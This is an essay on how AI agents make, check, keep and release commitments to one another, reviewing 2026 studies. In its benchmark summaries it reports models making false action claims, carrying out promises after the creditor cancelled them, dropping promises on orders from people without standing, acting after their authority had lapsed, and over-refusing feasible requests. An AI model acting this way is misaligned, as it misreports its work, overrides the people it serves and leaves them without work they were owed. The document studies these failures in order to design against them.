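All of this assumes that W owes something to E in particular. In *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, Singh (2008) defines a practical commitment as an agent "being obliged to another" to bring about a condition. Bergstra and Burgess hold that a large class of promises can be explained without mentioning obligations, but they don't extend this to every promise. For example, a witness who promises a court to tell the truth creates an obligation that a full account of the promise may have to include.

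Bergstra and Burgess argue that an agent that makes a promise knows what else it has promised, so it can notice a conflict and resolve it. Obligations, however, can come from many sources at once. W may face a privacy law, an instruction from its owner and a demand from E, with no way to reconcile them except by negotiating with all three sources. They conclude that someone who wants an agent to comply with a rule should get the agent to promise to follow it.

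This is a good argument against relying on rules that outsiders impose, but it is much weaker against Singh's commitments, which come from the debtor's own messages. W created its commitment to E and can check that commitment against its others, as it could with a promise.

They also argue that reducing computers' promises to obligations is a mistake because computers cannot feel ethical responsibility. But Singh's definition doesn't require the debtor to feel anything. Their better objection is that some promises concern the past, and nobody can now be obliged to have fed a cat. Singh's second category, the dialectical commitment, answers much of this objection because it lets an agent take a position on a fact and lets others hold it to that position.

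The remaining disagreement is about whether the parties need to agree on whether a promise has been kept. For Bergstra and Burgess, the answer depends on who is judging, and a promise counts as broken only when no reasonable observer could say that it has been kept or still might be. If W thinks that it kept its promise and E disagrees, their theory contains both assessments. Researchers in Singh's tradition treat such a difference as a fault, and the work on alignment exists to repair it.

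Promise theory gives a designer less to build. Each agent publishes its promises and judges those of others, with no need for transaction numbers or notices, and the same scheme works for a router or a file. But when W and E disagree, the scheme doesn't give their owners a shared answer to act on. It also describes how promises end in less detail. Bergstra and Burgess describe a promiser withdrawing a promise by making a later one that conflicts with it, whereas a commitment record distinguishes between W cancelling the commitment and E releasing W from it.

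A designer who chooses commitments has to define the effect of every message, number the transactions, send the notices and keep resending whatever gets lost. The commitment record also omits the acceptances, so it has two entries for the running example, while the promise graph had five arrows. R therefore can't see from the record that W has room for only 30 of the 40 figures.

The simpler scheme is probably enough for a company managing its own servers. When R, W and E belong to different companies, the extra work seems worth it, because someone will eventually want to know who owes whom a refund.

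### Growing a commitment graph without a planner

A team can also fail because nobody in it is clearly responsible for a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams acted less safely, and much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Making one agent the safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Letting the agents talk in a group or criticise each other's work didn't reliably help.

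A coordinator isn't always available, particularly among agents from different companies. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) try to assign responsibility without one in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. In their mechanism, RCM, an agent that needs help asks another agent, and each request creates a commitment record. The agent that asks is the delegator (the creditor), and the one that agrees is the delegatee (the debtor).

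The delegatee must do the work and report anything important that changes. The delegator must monitor the work, check the result and step in if something goes wrong. In this sense of "delegation", the original debtor still owes the debt. If E asks W for a report and W asks R for a table, W still owes E the report.

The record includes the outcome requested, the conditions for starting and finishing, the permissions, the budget and the timing. Every proposal also has a version number, and a change takes effect only when both parties agree to the new version. RCM then works as follows:

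1. The team starts with one or more agreed commitments to do the overall task. Each debtor begins work on its own, in parallel with the others.
2. A debtor looks at its own commitments and messages. It then does some of the work, asks another agent for help, or attends to work that it has already handed out.
3. A set of rules blocks actions that don't fit the state of a commitment, such as starting work on a request before agreeing to it.
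4. When another agent agrees to help, it becomes a debtor and follows the same procedure. The system records which larger commitment its work supports.
5. If an agent fails to deliver, its delegator closes the commitment and may look for a replacement.
6. When a commitment ends, the system closes or releases the smaller commitments that supported it.

Together, these records form a commitment graph that grows and shrinks as the work goes on, and no agent sees all of it. In the example, E knows about the report, R knows about the table, and W knows about both. If R fails, W must find another supplier because it still owes E a report. Burgess similarly advises a receiver to arrange a second source, but here W has accepted that job as part of its commitment to E, and R still answers to W for the table.

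Nguyen and colleagues tested RCM with teams of 16 agents on two sets of office-style tasks, Claw-Eval and Claw-Eval-Live. Claw-Eval has 300 tasks and includes deliberate tool failures. The researchers divided the tools among the agents so that none could finish a task alone. They compared RCM with ten other ways of organising a team, including open broadcast, debate, fixed roles and automatically optimised workflows. Each score is out of 100 and is the average of three runs.

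| Tasks and model | RCM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval, Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 44.3 (AgentVerse) |
| Claw-Eval, GPT-5.4 | 72.8 | 66.5 (AgentVerse) |
| Claw-Eval-Live, Qwen3-4B | 61.4 | 59.5 (Sparse MAD) |
| Claw-Eval-Live, GPT-5.4 | 79.4 | 71.9 (AgentVerse) |

AgentVerse gives agents designed roles, and Sparse MAD has each agent debate only a few others. RCM leads by a large margin in one row and a small margin in another. On mathematics and programming problems that need no delegation, RCM with GPT-5.4 roughly matched the best alternatives.

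The researchers also examined how agents responded when a tool failed. With GPT-5.4 on Claw-Eval, RCM's agents reported every failure and changed course after 99% of them, and 67% of those changes solved or worked around the problem. For GPTSwarm, one of the optimised workflows, the figures were 95%, 95% and 32.5%. So agents under other arrangements often noticed failures and responded, but with little effect. AutoGen came close to RCM on the last measure, at 64%, though its agents reported fewer failures. The comparisons are slightly imprecise because Nguyen and colleagues calculated each method's percentages from the failures its own agents met.

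They then removed parts of RCM one at a time. With GPT-5.4, the Claw-Eval score fell from 72.8 to 60.4 without the delegator's explicit responsibility, to 50.4 without the delegatee's, to 56.6 without the life cycle, and to 46.7 without the structured messages. This is decent evidence that the records help. But the score also fell to 61.5 when the task initially went only to the most relevant agent instead of to all 16. That is below AgentVerse's 66.5, so RCM's lead depends partly on how many agents start with the task.

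RCM also helped to trace failures. The Who&When test involves finding which agent caused a team to fail and at which step. At naming the agent, RCM scored 66.3 with GPT-5.4, while the best of the other models listed, Gemini-2.5-Flash, scored 55.6. RCM scored 54.9 with the much smaller Qwen3-4B, so the choice of model may explain a good part of the gain.

None of these experiments measures how often agents kept their commitments when they had a reason not to, because the agents shared a task and had nothing to gain by dropping it. RCM also gives the delegator a great deal of control over the record. Only the delegator can mark work as discharged or violated, and the delegator both cancels and releases commitments. If W received a perfect table but never verified it, R's commitment would stay open or expire, and R would have no entry to show that it had delivered. That may be acceptable within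 one team, but if the agents belonged to different companies, R's owner would want a say in what is recorded, or at least a receipt for the delivery.

### Commitments about a shared graph

A creditor's power over the record matters less if anyone can repeat the check. In *G2CP*, Ben Khaled and Monticolo (2026) make checks repeatable by having agents exchange operations on a shared knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them, instead of prose. Their agents help technicians repair industrial machines. An agent sends a command to start at bearing B-4521, follow the links labelled "addressed by" for one step, and return what it finds, rather than asking for "the repair procedure for the bearing".

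Each type of message creates a commitment. An agent that receives a request owes the sender the result or an error message. An agent that reports a result commits to the claim that the result is in the graph, which is what Singh calls a dialectical commitment. The other agent can check this by running the same operation and comparing the answers, and a log stores every message for later checks.

Ben Khaled and Monticolo compared G2CP with agents that exchanged ordinary prose, agents that exchanged structured JSON messages, and a single agent. All of them had the same graph and the same language models. On 500 synthetic questions, the results were:

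| | G2CP | Prose | JSON | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 67% | 74% | 71% |
| Unsupported claims | 2% | 23% | 18% | 14% |
| Tokens between agents, per question | 768 | 2,847 | 2,134 | 1,456 |

On 21 real maintenance cases, G2CP gave the right diagnosis in 18 and the prose agents in 11. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the earlier results. The experiment shows that precise references help, and the prose agents' errors are a reason to be wary of relying on wording such as "most of the figures". It provides little evidence about commitments themselves, because when the researchers removed features to see which ones mattered, they removed parts of the message format, such as explicit identifiers and the number of steps, but not the commitments.

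G2CP has two weaknesses as a scheme for promises. A request binds the agent that receives it before that agent has agreed. This works if every agent has accepted such requests in advance as part of its role, but R's owner would be unlikely to let W create obligations for R just by asking. The protocol also has no message for releasing an agent from a commitment, so the receiver can get out of one only by returning an error.

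Replaying an operation also works only for information that is already in the graph, and the researchers estimate that building a graph takes 200 to 500 hours. If W could search a graph containing all 40 of R's figures, it could check every one, but it would have little need for R.

### Commitment records and the A2A and MCP standards

Companies are unlikely to adopt a new message system just to record debts, so it matters whether existing standards can carry these records. Nguyen and colleagues separate what RCM's messages mean from how they are delivered, an approach they take from MCP and A2A. The messages could travel inside an A2A extension, for example, or over a local message system. RCM supplies the identity of each commitment, its version number and the rules for changing its state. The agents' own software would keep the record, however the messages are delivered.

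This fits the complaint in *When Machines Make Promises They Don't Mean* that neither standard marks which messages are commitments. If R replies "I'll have it by two" in an ordinary message, W's software has to recognise the commitment and fill in the debtor, the creditor and the condition. A designer who wants those entries, and a release that both sides will recognise, should add them in an extension and get every participating company to support it. Otherwise W may record a release that R's software treats as an ordinary message.

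## Checking that a promise can be kept before making it

W can record R's commitment correctly even if R has no way of producing a table. Before R says yes, its software should check that:

1. R has a tool that can do the work, such as access to the right database.
2. R will be running when the work has to be done.
3. Nobody else has to act, or anyone who does has promised to.
4. R hasn't already promised the same capacity to another agent.
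5. W's plan fits R's, so that both expect the same table in the same format.

The answers about tools, running time and third parties depend mostly on how R's owner configured R. R's spare capacity changes with every promise it makes, and only W can supply W's plan.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

Tang and colleagues call a promise an empty commitment if it concerns something after the agent's current turn and nothing in the agent's set-up can carry it out. A turn is everything an agent does between receiving a message and handing back control. A broken promise comes to light only when the deadline passes, but an empty one is hopeless from the start, so software can catch it as soon as the agent makes it. It can be empty for three reasons:

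- **Capability failure:** no tool does what the agent promised. R says it will email the table but has no email tool.
- **Temporal failure:** the agent won't be running at the right moment. R says it will start at 13:00, but it runs only when a message arrives and it has no scheduler.
- **Agentive failure:** someone else has to act, and the agent can't arrange it. W tells E that a human colleague will check the figures, but W has no way to give people work.

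If R does have a scheduler, its promise to start at 13:00 is feasible, but R still has to schedule the job. A promise is anchored if the agent calls the necessary tool in the same turn, and unanchored otherwise. Instead of making a promise, a model can also write "Done, the job is scheduled" without having called any tool. Tang and colleagues count this separately as a false action claim.

W's promise to E needs care because it depends on an event. W can keep the promise if R's message with the table starts W running, but if R puts the table in a storage service that doesn't notify W, W may never run. E would then get no report, even though the table arrived on time.

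Under these rules, an agent can promise that other people will do something, as long as it files a ticket with them. This is reasonable in the test because the set-up guarantees that a support team acts on tickets. It is too lenient between companies, because a ticket that W files with R's owner is only a request, so W still needs a promise from R.

### How often language models make empty promises

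To measure this, Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests for something to happen later: 93 for reminders, and 50 each for monitoring an event, a callback from a person, a later delivery, and remembering something for the next conversation. They gave each request to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, in five set-ups. The table shows how often the models failed when they were given a list of the tools but weren't told when they would run or what they would remember. A failure is an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false action claim.

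| Set-up | Failures |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools (clock, calculator, document search) | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and tickets to a human team | 23.7% |

Each extra tool mainly removed the failures it was suited to. With a scheduler, temporal failures almost disappeared, but 32% of the models' promises were still empty because they involved things like sending an email or remembering a preference. The models failed less often without tools (30.6%) when told to act as customer support for a utility company, but 27% of their promises were then about what a colleague would do, compared with 1% for a general assistant. An agent that speaks for a company is therefore more likely to make promises on other people's behalf, which promise theory forbids.

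The 45.9% figure depends heavily on which requests were tested. About half came from templates that the researchers wrote, and models failed on these about twice as often as on real voice-assistant commands. The software that labelled the replies also mistook some refusals for promises. Even if every disagreement between the software and the human labels were resolved in the models' favour, the rate would be at least 31.5%. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, fewer than 2 replies in 1,000 contained an empty promise or false claim, mainly because people rarely asked a chatbot to do something later. W does ask R to do something later, so the benchmark is probably a better guide than the chat logs to agents that supply each other.

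GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in only 4.4% of its replies without tools, mostly because it declined requests. In 81.6% of cases it explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted, and it often suggested another way to get it done. Those replies were honest, but they don't show whether the model would use tools if it had them. When it had a scheduler, it backed up its reply with a call in 34.8% of cases, compared with 54.8% for the smaller models, although the scheduler could fully handle about two thirds of the requests. It usually asked a question first, such as what time the user wanted the reminder.

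Asking may be right, and each test ended after one turn, so nobody knows how often the call would have followed. Only 1.2% of the promises that GPT-6.1 Sol could have kept lacked the necessary call, and the margin of error includes zero. GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled the replies, including its own. A supplier can achieve a very low failure rate by never agreeing to anything, which is a problem for W. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, failed in half of its replies without tools, but called the scheduler in 77% of them when it had one.

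### Three fixes and what they cost

The researchers then tried three ways to reduce the failures. First, they added a short paragraph of facts about when the model runs and what it remembers. Second, they replaced that paragraph with a "capability card", which also gives instructions, such as never to promise a later action without scheduling it. Third, they left the instructions unchanged and had software check each reply, and the model rewrote any that failed.

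A fix is no use if it makes a model refuse everything, so they also measured over-refusal, or how often a model declines something it could have done. The table gives the changes in percentage points. Before any fix, models with a scheduler had a failure rate of 14.8% and an over-refusal rate of 6.9%. Models without tools couldn't do anything later, so over-refusal doesn't apply to them.

| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
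|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking and rewriting is the best of these, though it raised over-refusal by 5 points in the set-up with memory. It also requires an extra check for every reply, and about three in ten of the replies it flagged in the human-labelled sample were false alarms.

None of the fixes made the models call the scheduler more reliably. The rewriting step can't add a call, so it changes "I'll remind you at nine" to a statement that no reminder exists. For R, it may work better to have the model request a job from the scheduler and have ordinary software send W the promise only after the scheduler confirms the job. This is untested, and the software would have to check that the job matches the promise. Tang and colleagues checked only that the model called a suitable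 tool, so they would have counted a promise as anchored even if the job was scheduled for the wrong day.

### Capacity that R has already promised

R can have the right tools and a working scheduler and still promise too much. Suppose R can compile 50 figures an hour and is free from 13:00. W asks for 40 figures by 14:00, and another writer agent, V, asks for 40 by the same time. Either table is feasible alone, but R can't produce both. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, give the necessary rule in a design for booking hotel rooms:

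amount already promised + new amount ≤ total capacity

For W, 0 + 40 is within 50, so R can accept. For V, 40 + 40 = 80 exceeds 50, so R must refuse or offer something else. W's table takes 48 minutes, which leaves 12 minutes for V. R could offer V 10 figures by 14:00 and the other 30 by 14:36.

The rule has to apply to a period of time. If R were free from noon, it could compile 100 figures by 14:00 and keep both promises. Taking turns, which Burgess suggests for overfull car parks, works only if the deadlines leave enough time.

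R might accept both requests on purpose, like the airline that sells too many seats. If each writer has a 10% chance of cancelling, both will still want their tables 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and R will let one of them down. Overbooking makes more sense for an airline with 120 passengers, because the number who don't turn up is much easier to predict.

Even the correct rule fails if R applies it at the wrong moment. Suppose both requests arrive at noon and R handles them in separate sessions. Each session finds that R has promised nothing, and each accepts 40 figures. Eberhardt and Habiba therefore put the check and the reservation into one transaction, a database operation that finishes before another can change the same record. The second session would find 40 figures reserved and refuse the request. Everyone who can use R's capacity, including R's owner, has to follow the same rule.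 If the owner gives R an urgent job without entering it in the database, the database will show capacity that R doesn't have.

Their design also covers the buyer's side. If W is paying for the table, W sets the money aside when it accepts R's offer and keeps it aside until it learns whether R confirmed. W can't free the money just because R's deadline has passed without a message, since a confirmation may still be on its way. A network failure can therefore tie up W's money for a long time. The researchers have specified the rules for money and rooms and tested them on a small formal model, but haven't yet implemented them.

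In *OutfitterBench*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models track capacity by themselves. Each of seven models ran a simulated camping equipment rental shop for 200 days and received about 1,100 booking requests. The shop's software confirms a booking without checking that the equipment will be available, so the model has to check. For GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, about 2–5% of confirmations left an earlier booking short of equipment in the projected schedule. For the other four models, the figure was 14–20%.

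GPT-6.1 Sol, which made the most money, still double-booked its only long-running lantern, even though it had looked up the existing booking before accepting the new one. The new customer collected the lantern first, so the shop had to cancel the earlier booking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made a more worrying mistake. It noticed that it would have only one usable chair for a booking that needed three, because the others were due back that day and needed cleaning. But it had already confirmed the booking, and it took its own confirmation as evidence that the shop could reuse chairs on the day they came back.

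A simple program with fixed prices and a calendar made more money on average than six of the seven models. It accepted only profitable bookings for which the calendar showed enough equipment. Its sensible prices and low costs also contributed to its success, and it served fewer bookings than any of the models. The test used only two simulated worlds, with one run per model in each. But the models' mistakes often involved simple date overlaps, which ordinary software handles well.

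R's owner may not want W to know how busy R is or who its other customers are. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents*, describe a system that lets a supplier state only what the buyer needs to know, such as that it can commit to at least 90 units. Constraint solvers, programs that search for a plan that satisfies a set of limits, check quantities, budgets and timing. A language model may propose terms but can't mark a missing fact as confirmed. If a required check is incomplete, the system rejects the proposal, leaves it pending or asks for more information. It also records whether a search ran out of time or showed that no plan exists, so W would know whether it was worth asking again.

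A supplier in this scheme can temporarily hold capacity while the parties negotiate. For example, R could hold 40 figures for W until 12:10 and then offer them to V. If W accepts at 12:15, R has to check its capacity again.

### Comparing two plans before anyone is committed

R may be able to supply what it offers and still be no use to W, if W expected something else. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes two agents compare their plans before either is committed to anything. The agents work in pairs in the video game Minecraft, and each has information the other needs. For instance, one agent knows that a customer has ordered a crafting table, while the other knows which of them has to build it.

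Each message contains the sender's own plan, marked SELF, and the work it wants from its partner, marked REQ. A simplified message might read:

- SELF: obtain 8 oak planks > deliver 8 oak planks to A
- REQ A: craft 1 crafting table

The > sign means "and then". The two agents reach a commitment as follows:

1. The sender's language model writes the message, and software checks that it uses known skills, items and places.
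2. The partner's model writes a plan in response. Alternatively, ordinary software turns the request directly into a plan.
3. Software compares the plans. The partner's plan must match the request, and both sides must agree on who hands over what, how much and where. The combined steps must not form a loop.
4. If the plans pass, the software creates two commitments. The sender owes the planks, and the partner owes the crafting table once it has received them.

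In another version, the partner can accept the proposal, reject it or make a counteroffer, such as asking the sender to build the table before handing it over. A rejection creates no commitment. After a counteroffer, the sender revises its plan and the software compares the two again.

This comparison would catch the earlier deadlock over whether the table or the payment comes first. It is also stricter than promise theory. If R offers 40 figures and W has room for 30, under promise theory 30 would pass, but GenCoord creates no commitment until the quantities agree. The stricter rule suits R and W better because W finds out about the difference before it starts writing.

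Zhu and colleagues tested the method on tasks that varied where the materials went, what the partner made from them, who did which part, and what happened next. They trained a small language model (0.8 billion parameters) to use their short format. They compared it with the same model trained to write the same information in JSON and one trained to converse freely before submitting a structured plan.

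| Format | Tasks completed | Median time to reach a commitment | Bytes sent between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short format | 128 of 128 | 2.3 s | 76 |
| JSON | 128 of 128 | 7.1 s | 303 |
| Free conversation | 128 of 128 | 7.1 s | 1,061 |

The much larger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 768 trials with the short format and 766 with conversation, but it produced 2.8 times as many output tokens with conversation. It took an average of 4.3 seconds to reach a commitment with the short format and 6.2 seconds with conversation.

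Agents also did better when they committed to several steps at once instead of deciding again after each stage. On kinds of task they hadn't trained on, they succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% when they decided again after each stage, and made about a third fewer decisions. The Minecraft worlds didn't change during a task, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a disadvantage a long commitment is when circumstances change.

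These results show that agents can exchange checkable plans quickly, but not how many failures the comparison prevents, because the conversing agents also had to submit a structured plan that software checked. A fair test of the comparison would need a group of agents that started work without it.

### Promises that pass the check and still fail

Zhu and colleagues deliberately introduced faults and ran 256 trials of each, which provides the best evidence on what the comparison misses. The software caught every fault, but often only after the agents had made their commitments. The last column gives a similar fault for R and W.

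| Fault | When the software caught it | Similar fault |
|---|---|---|
| The plans disagree about the handover | Before any commitment | R offers a scanned page and W expects a spreadsheet |
| The sender hands over too little | At the handover | R sends 25 figures |
| The partner loses materials after receiving them | When the work should be finished | W's software deletes the table |
| The plans agree on the wrong job | On comparison with the original task | Both plan for 2024 figures, but E wanted 2025 |

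Two agents that agree on the wrong job can keep every promise and still produce nothing useful. In one experiment, researchers gave DeepSeek misleading feedback about who should do the crafting. It formed 403 commitments in 480 trials and the agents fulfilled all of them, but no trial completed the original task. In another experiment, agents had to work out their assignments from written descriptions. In 2,181 of the 2,198 failures that followed a commitment, the agents had done exactly what they agreed to do. To catch this error, W would have to compare its agreement with R against E's original request.

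R may also have the right tool and still do the job badly, for example by misreading the tables in a database. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training a model with about 7 billion parameters to state how confident it is, and rewarding it when its confidence matches the outcome. In a text-based game of household tasks, the model got better at telling early on which tasks it would fail, but it did not learn to tell which attempts at a given task would fail. An R trained this way might learn to turn down tables of hospital statistics, for example, but it still couldn't warn W that it would misread a particular table.

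Some failures arise only after R makes its promise. Wang and colleagues distinguish a contract that is valid now from one that remains feasible, and note that a later fault can prevent a valid contract from being fulfilled. R's database may go down at 13:30, or R's owner may decide at 13:45 that another customer matters more. A check at noon can't rule out either, but R can repeat it whenever its tools, capacity or instructions change. If the database goes down at 13:30, repeating the check would let R give W half an hour's warning that the table won't arrive on time.

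## Releasing and changing a promise

If R's database fails at 13:30, R can warn W, but R still owes a table at 14:00 until someone releases it or the parties agree on a new deadline. Promises may also need to end when nothing has gone wrong. If E cancels the report at 13:00 and W can't release R, then R compiles 40 figures that nobody wants and turns V away because it is still holding capacity for W.

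Letting old promises lapse automatically is not a good substitute. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026) describes robot software that sometimes dropped waiting tasks after a certain time, and warns that this can discard obligations that still matter. It recommends recording which events complete, cancel or expire each task. The difficulty for R is deciding whose message counts as a cancellation.

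### Who has standing

Suppose V, which wants the capacity that R is holding for W, writes to R at 13:10, "Don't bother with W's table." Under the simplest rule, that R follows the most recent instruction, R would drop the table and V could take W's place in the queue just by asking.

Another rule is to obey the highest-ranked user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives each user an authority level from 1 to 10. If a chief executive tells a shared assistant to halt a project and an engineer tells it to continue, the assistant should obey the chief executive. *Harness-MU* (2026) uses a similar fixed ranking and follows lower-ranked users only where their requests are compatible with the top user's.

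The right to release an assistant from a promise does not depend on rank, although ranking is a sensible way to settle competing instructions. A manager may outrank the person to whom the assistant made the promise and still have no right to give it up. W might also go offline and name a junior agent to decide about the table, and under a ranking that agent's decision would not count. Companies also have no common ranking, since a director of V's company is not senior to anyone at W's.

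*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* replaces both rules with standing, which is the entitlement to release a particular commitment. For a commitment c, the people with standing are:

St(c) = {the creditor} ∪ {anyone the creditor named to decide on c} ∪ {anyone the operator's policy allows to release c}

An agent's standing to release another from a commitment depends on the commitment as well as the agent. E can release W from the report but can't release R from the table, even though R is compiling the table for E's report.

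The policy part of this definition works well inside one company, the setting of the study. Between companies, R's operator could write a policy that lets R's own manager release R, so a policy should count only if W's owner has also accepted it.

The right response also depends on the kind of message:

- **A direct release or a clear hint** ("looks like we won't need the table") ends the promise if the speaker has standing.
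- **A second-hand report** ("W told me it doesn't need the table") is only evidence of what W did, so R should ask W.
- **A factual claim** ("that database has closed") can come from anyone, but R should check it before dropping the promise.
- **A reinstatement** ("go ahead after all") requires the same standing as a release.

Letting the creditor release the debtor doesn't suit every promise. Pruss (2015) imagines a manager who promises to fire an employee if the employee is late again. The promise would be pointless if the employee could cancel it after arriving late. Pruss considers that this may not be a promise at all, but also explores the possibility that some promises don't allow release by the creditor. A designer could often avoid the problem by recording someone else as the creditor, such as the colleagues who have to wait for the late employee.

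In the running example, the rule also lets W escape its promise to E without breaking it, because W's commitment expires if W releases R. E could prevent this by getting W to promise not to release R without E's agreement.

### Two opposite errors

According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), researchers rarely test whether cancelling an obligation stops an agent from acting on it. The release study tests this. In a typical episode, Alice asks an assistant in a company chat workspace to book a room once an agenda is final. The assistant promises to, in words the researchers wrote in advance. Later, someone tries to cancel. After one or twenty more steps of office chatter, another program announces that the agenda is final, and the test is whether the assistant then books the room.

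The researchers created 1,440 episodes by combining 15 situations, which differed in who cancelled and how, with two sets of instructions, two delays, eight kinds of task and three wordings. They used a quarter of the episodes to tune the test and reported results for the other 1,080.

A model can make two opposite errors. In an unauthorized release, it drops a promise without asking the creditor because someone with no right to release it said so. In an override, it carries out a promise after someone with that right has released it. A test has to measure both errors, because a model could avoid the first by never dropping a promise and the second by always dropping them.

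The table gives the rates when the instructions didn't mention who may cancel. The second column shows how often each model failed to act even though nobody had cancelled.

| Model | Dropped with no cancellation | Override | Unauthorized release | Obeyed a colleague's reinstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% | 18% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 53% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 32% | 61% | 67% |
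| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21% | 58% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% | 8% |

Two of the smaller models mostly made the override error. After the creditor cancelled the promise directly, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69% of runs. It typically replied "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" and booked the room a few turns later.

The larger models remembered cancellations but accepted them from the wrong people. When a colleague without standing cancelled directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. Sol's overall rate of wrongly dropped promises is much lower because it usually consulted the creditor when a colleague only hinted at a cancellation (92%) or a bot posted the notice (97%). Rank still influenced Sol, which checked 89% of colleagues' second-hand reports with the creditor but none of the manager's.

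Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them, so it was mostly forgetting them rather than obeying the cancellation. All of Sol's 17% came from one faulty type of task, in which the creditor asked for an announcement but never supplied the text. Without that type, Sol's unauthorized release rate was 27%, so the fault doesn't explain the result.

### Why the errors need different fixes

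To find the causes, the researchers gave the models progressively more information. They first added a sentence saying that only the person who was promised something (the creditor), or someone the creditor names, can release the agent from the promise. They then added an accurate record of who the creditor was, and finally whether the promise was still open. For each error, the table shows the results for one model prone to it.

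| Information given | Unauthorized release, Qwen3.8-27B | Override, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 53% |
| The one-sentence rule | 37% | 46% |
| A record of the creditor | 10% | 74% |
| A record of the creditor and the status | 10% | 32% |

Qwen3.8-27B needed the record to name the creditor, who could release the promise, and adding the status made no difference to this error. For Gemma, the record had to include the status, which showed whether anyone had released the promise. Gemma did worse when only the creditor was added, probably because the record still listed an open commitment to Alice after she had cancelled. A designer who stores the creditor should therefore store the status too.

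Letting the smaller models reason before each reply had a similar effect to using a larger model. Gemma kept better track of the conversation, and its override rate fell from 53% to 9%. But it also deferred more often to people who had no authority to release it from a promise, and its unauthorized release rate, after subtracting ordinary forgetting, rose from 11% to 46%.

The researchers also tested a one-paragraph policy that a company could use. Under it, only the requester or someone they name may cancel, and a manager has no such authority by default. The assistant must check any other cancellation with the requester and tell the requester if a delegate cancels. The policy raised GPT-6.1 Sol's strict accuracy from 50% to 81%. A run counts as strictly accurate only if the model took the right action and, where necessary, told the creditor why it had dropped the promise. But override persisted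 in the smaller models, and GPT-6 Luna's override rate rose from 21% to 49%.

### A ledger the agent keeps itself

In practice nobody can give an agent a perfect record, so the researchers let five of the models keep their own. Each model had one tool to record a promise and its creditor, and another to mark the promise open, released, done or on hold. The software displayed this record after every message. The override rate fell from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% for Gemma and from 21% to 0% for Luna. Llama kept its record fairly well but often ignored it.

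Without the policy, however, the models recorded between 42% and 85% of messages from people without standing as valid releases, and then acted on those entries. The ledger worked well only with the policy. For Luna, strict accuracy was 29% with neither, 43% with the ledger alone, 49% with the policy alone and 83% with both.

Luna gained the most from adding the ledger to the policy. The other four models gained between 4 and 10 percentage points, and the margins of error overlapped. The scores may also be slightly too high, because the language model that judged whether a message explained a drop was more lenient than the human annotator. The creditor in this test always answered the agent's first question immediately. If W is instead offline until 15:00 when R asks about V's message, R has to decide for itself. It should normally deliver the table, since nobody entitled to release R from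 the promise has done so.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) also found that a model followed its own notes better than an accurate list from someone else. Models were given procurement projects in which a user cancelled, reordered and repeated steps. A run succeeded only if the model handled every step correctly. With ten steps, Qwen3-235B without reasoning succeeded in 38% of runs using only the conversation, 55% with an accurate checklist and 70% with its own ledger. It succeeded in 98% with software that refused to carry out cancelled, blocked or already finished steps.

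Such software would stop R from sending a table that W had cancelled. It can't make R send one that W still wants, and it depends on a correct record. When Zhang and colleagues put about two errors per run into the record, success fell to 41%. If R's ledger wrongly accepted V's cancellation, the software would stop R from keeping its promise to W.

The software also has to check that approval still holds immediately before an agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes agents that should make a change only while their approval still holds. In 14 cases, the agents' tools could have revealed that their authority had changed. A GPT model completed the action without authority in 8 of these cases, and a Gemma model in 13. A Qwen model did so 15 times across all the tasks, and in 12 of those it had sent the final action together with the preparation, before any notice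 could arrive.

### Changing an agreement among several parties

A release ends one commitment, while a new deadline may affect several. Wang and colleagues deal with this in the contract system that lets suppliers keep their exact capacity private. In their main example, a buyer wants 100 units and accepts 90 at 10 each. In the first version of the contract, the supplier commits to provide the goods, a logistics company commits to transport them, and the buyer commits to pay once it has accepted them.

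Then a road closes, so the logistics agent offers faster carriage for an extra fee, and the companies negotiate a later date. In an ordinary exchange of messages, the logistics company might think everyone had agreed to the new date while the buyer still expected the old one. The contract system has three rules to prevent this.

Nobody can edit a version of a promise once it is in force. An amendment is a new version, and the old one applies until the new one replaces it. If talks about a new deadline fail, the original deadline stands. Some changes don't require an amendment. For example, a logistics company can choose another route if the delivery will still arrive on time, and a contract may already grant two extra days after a confirmed disruption.

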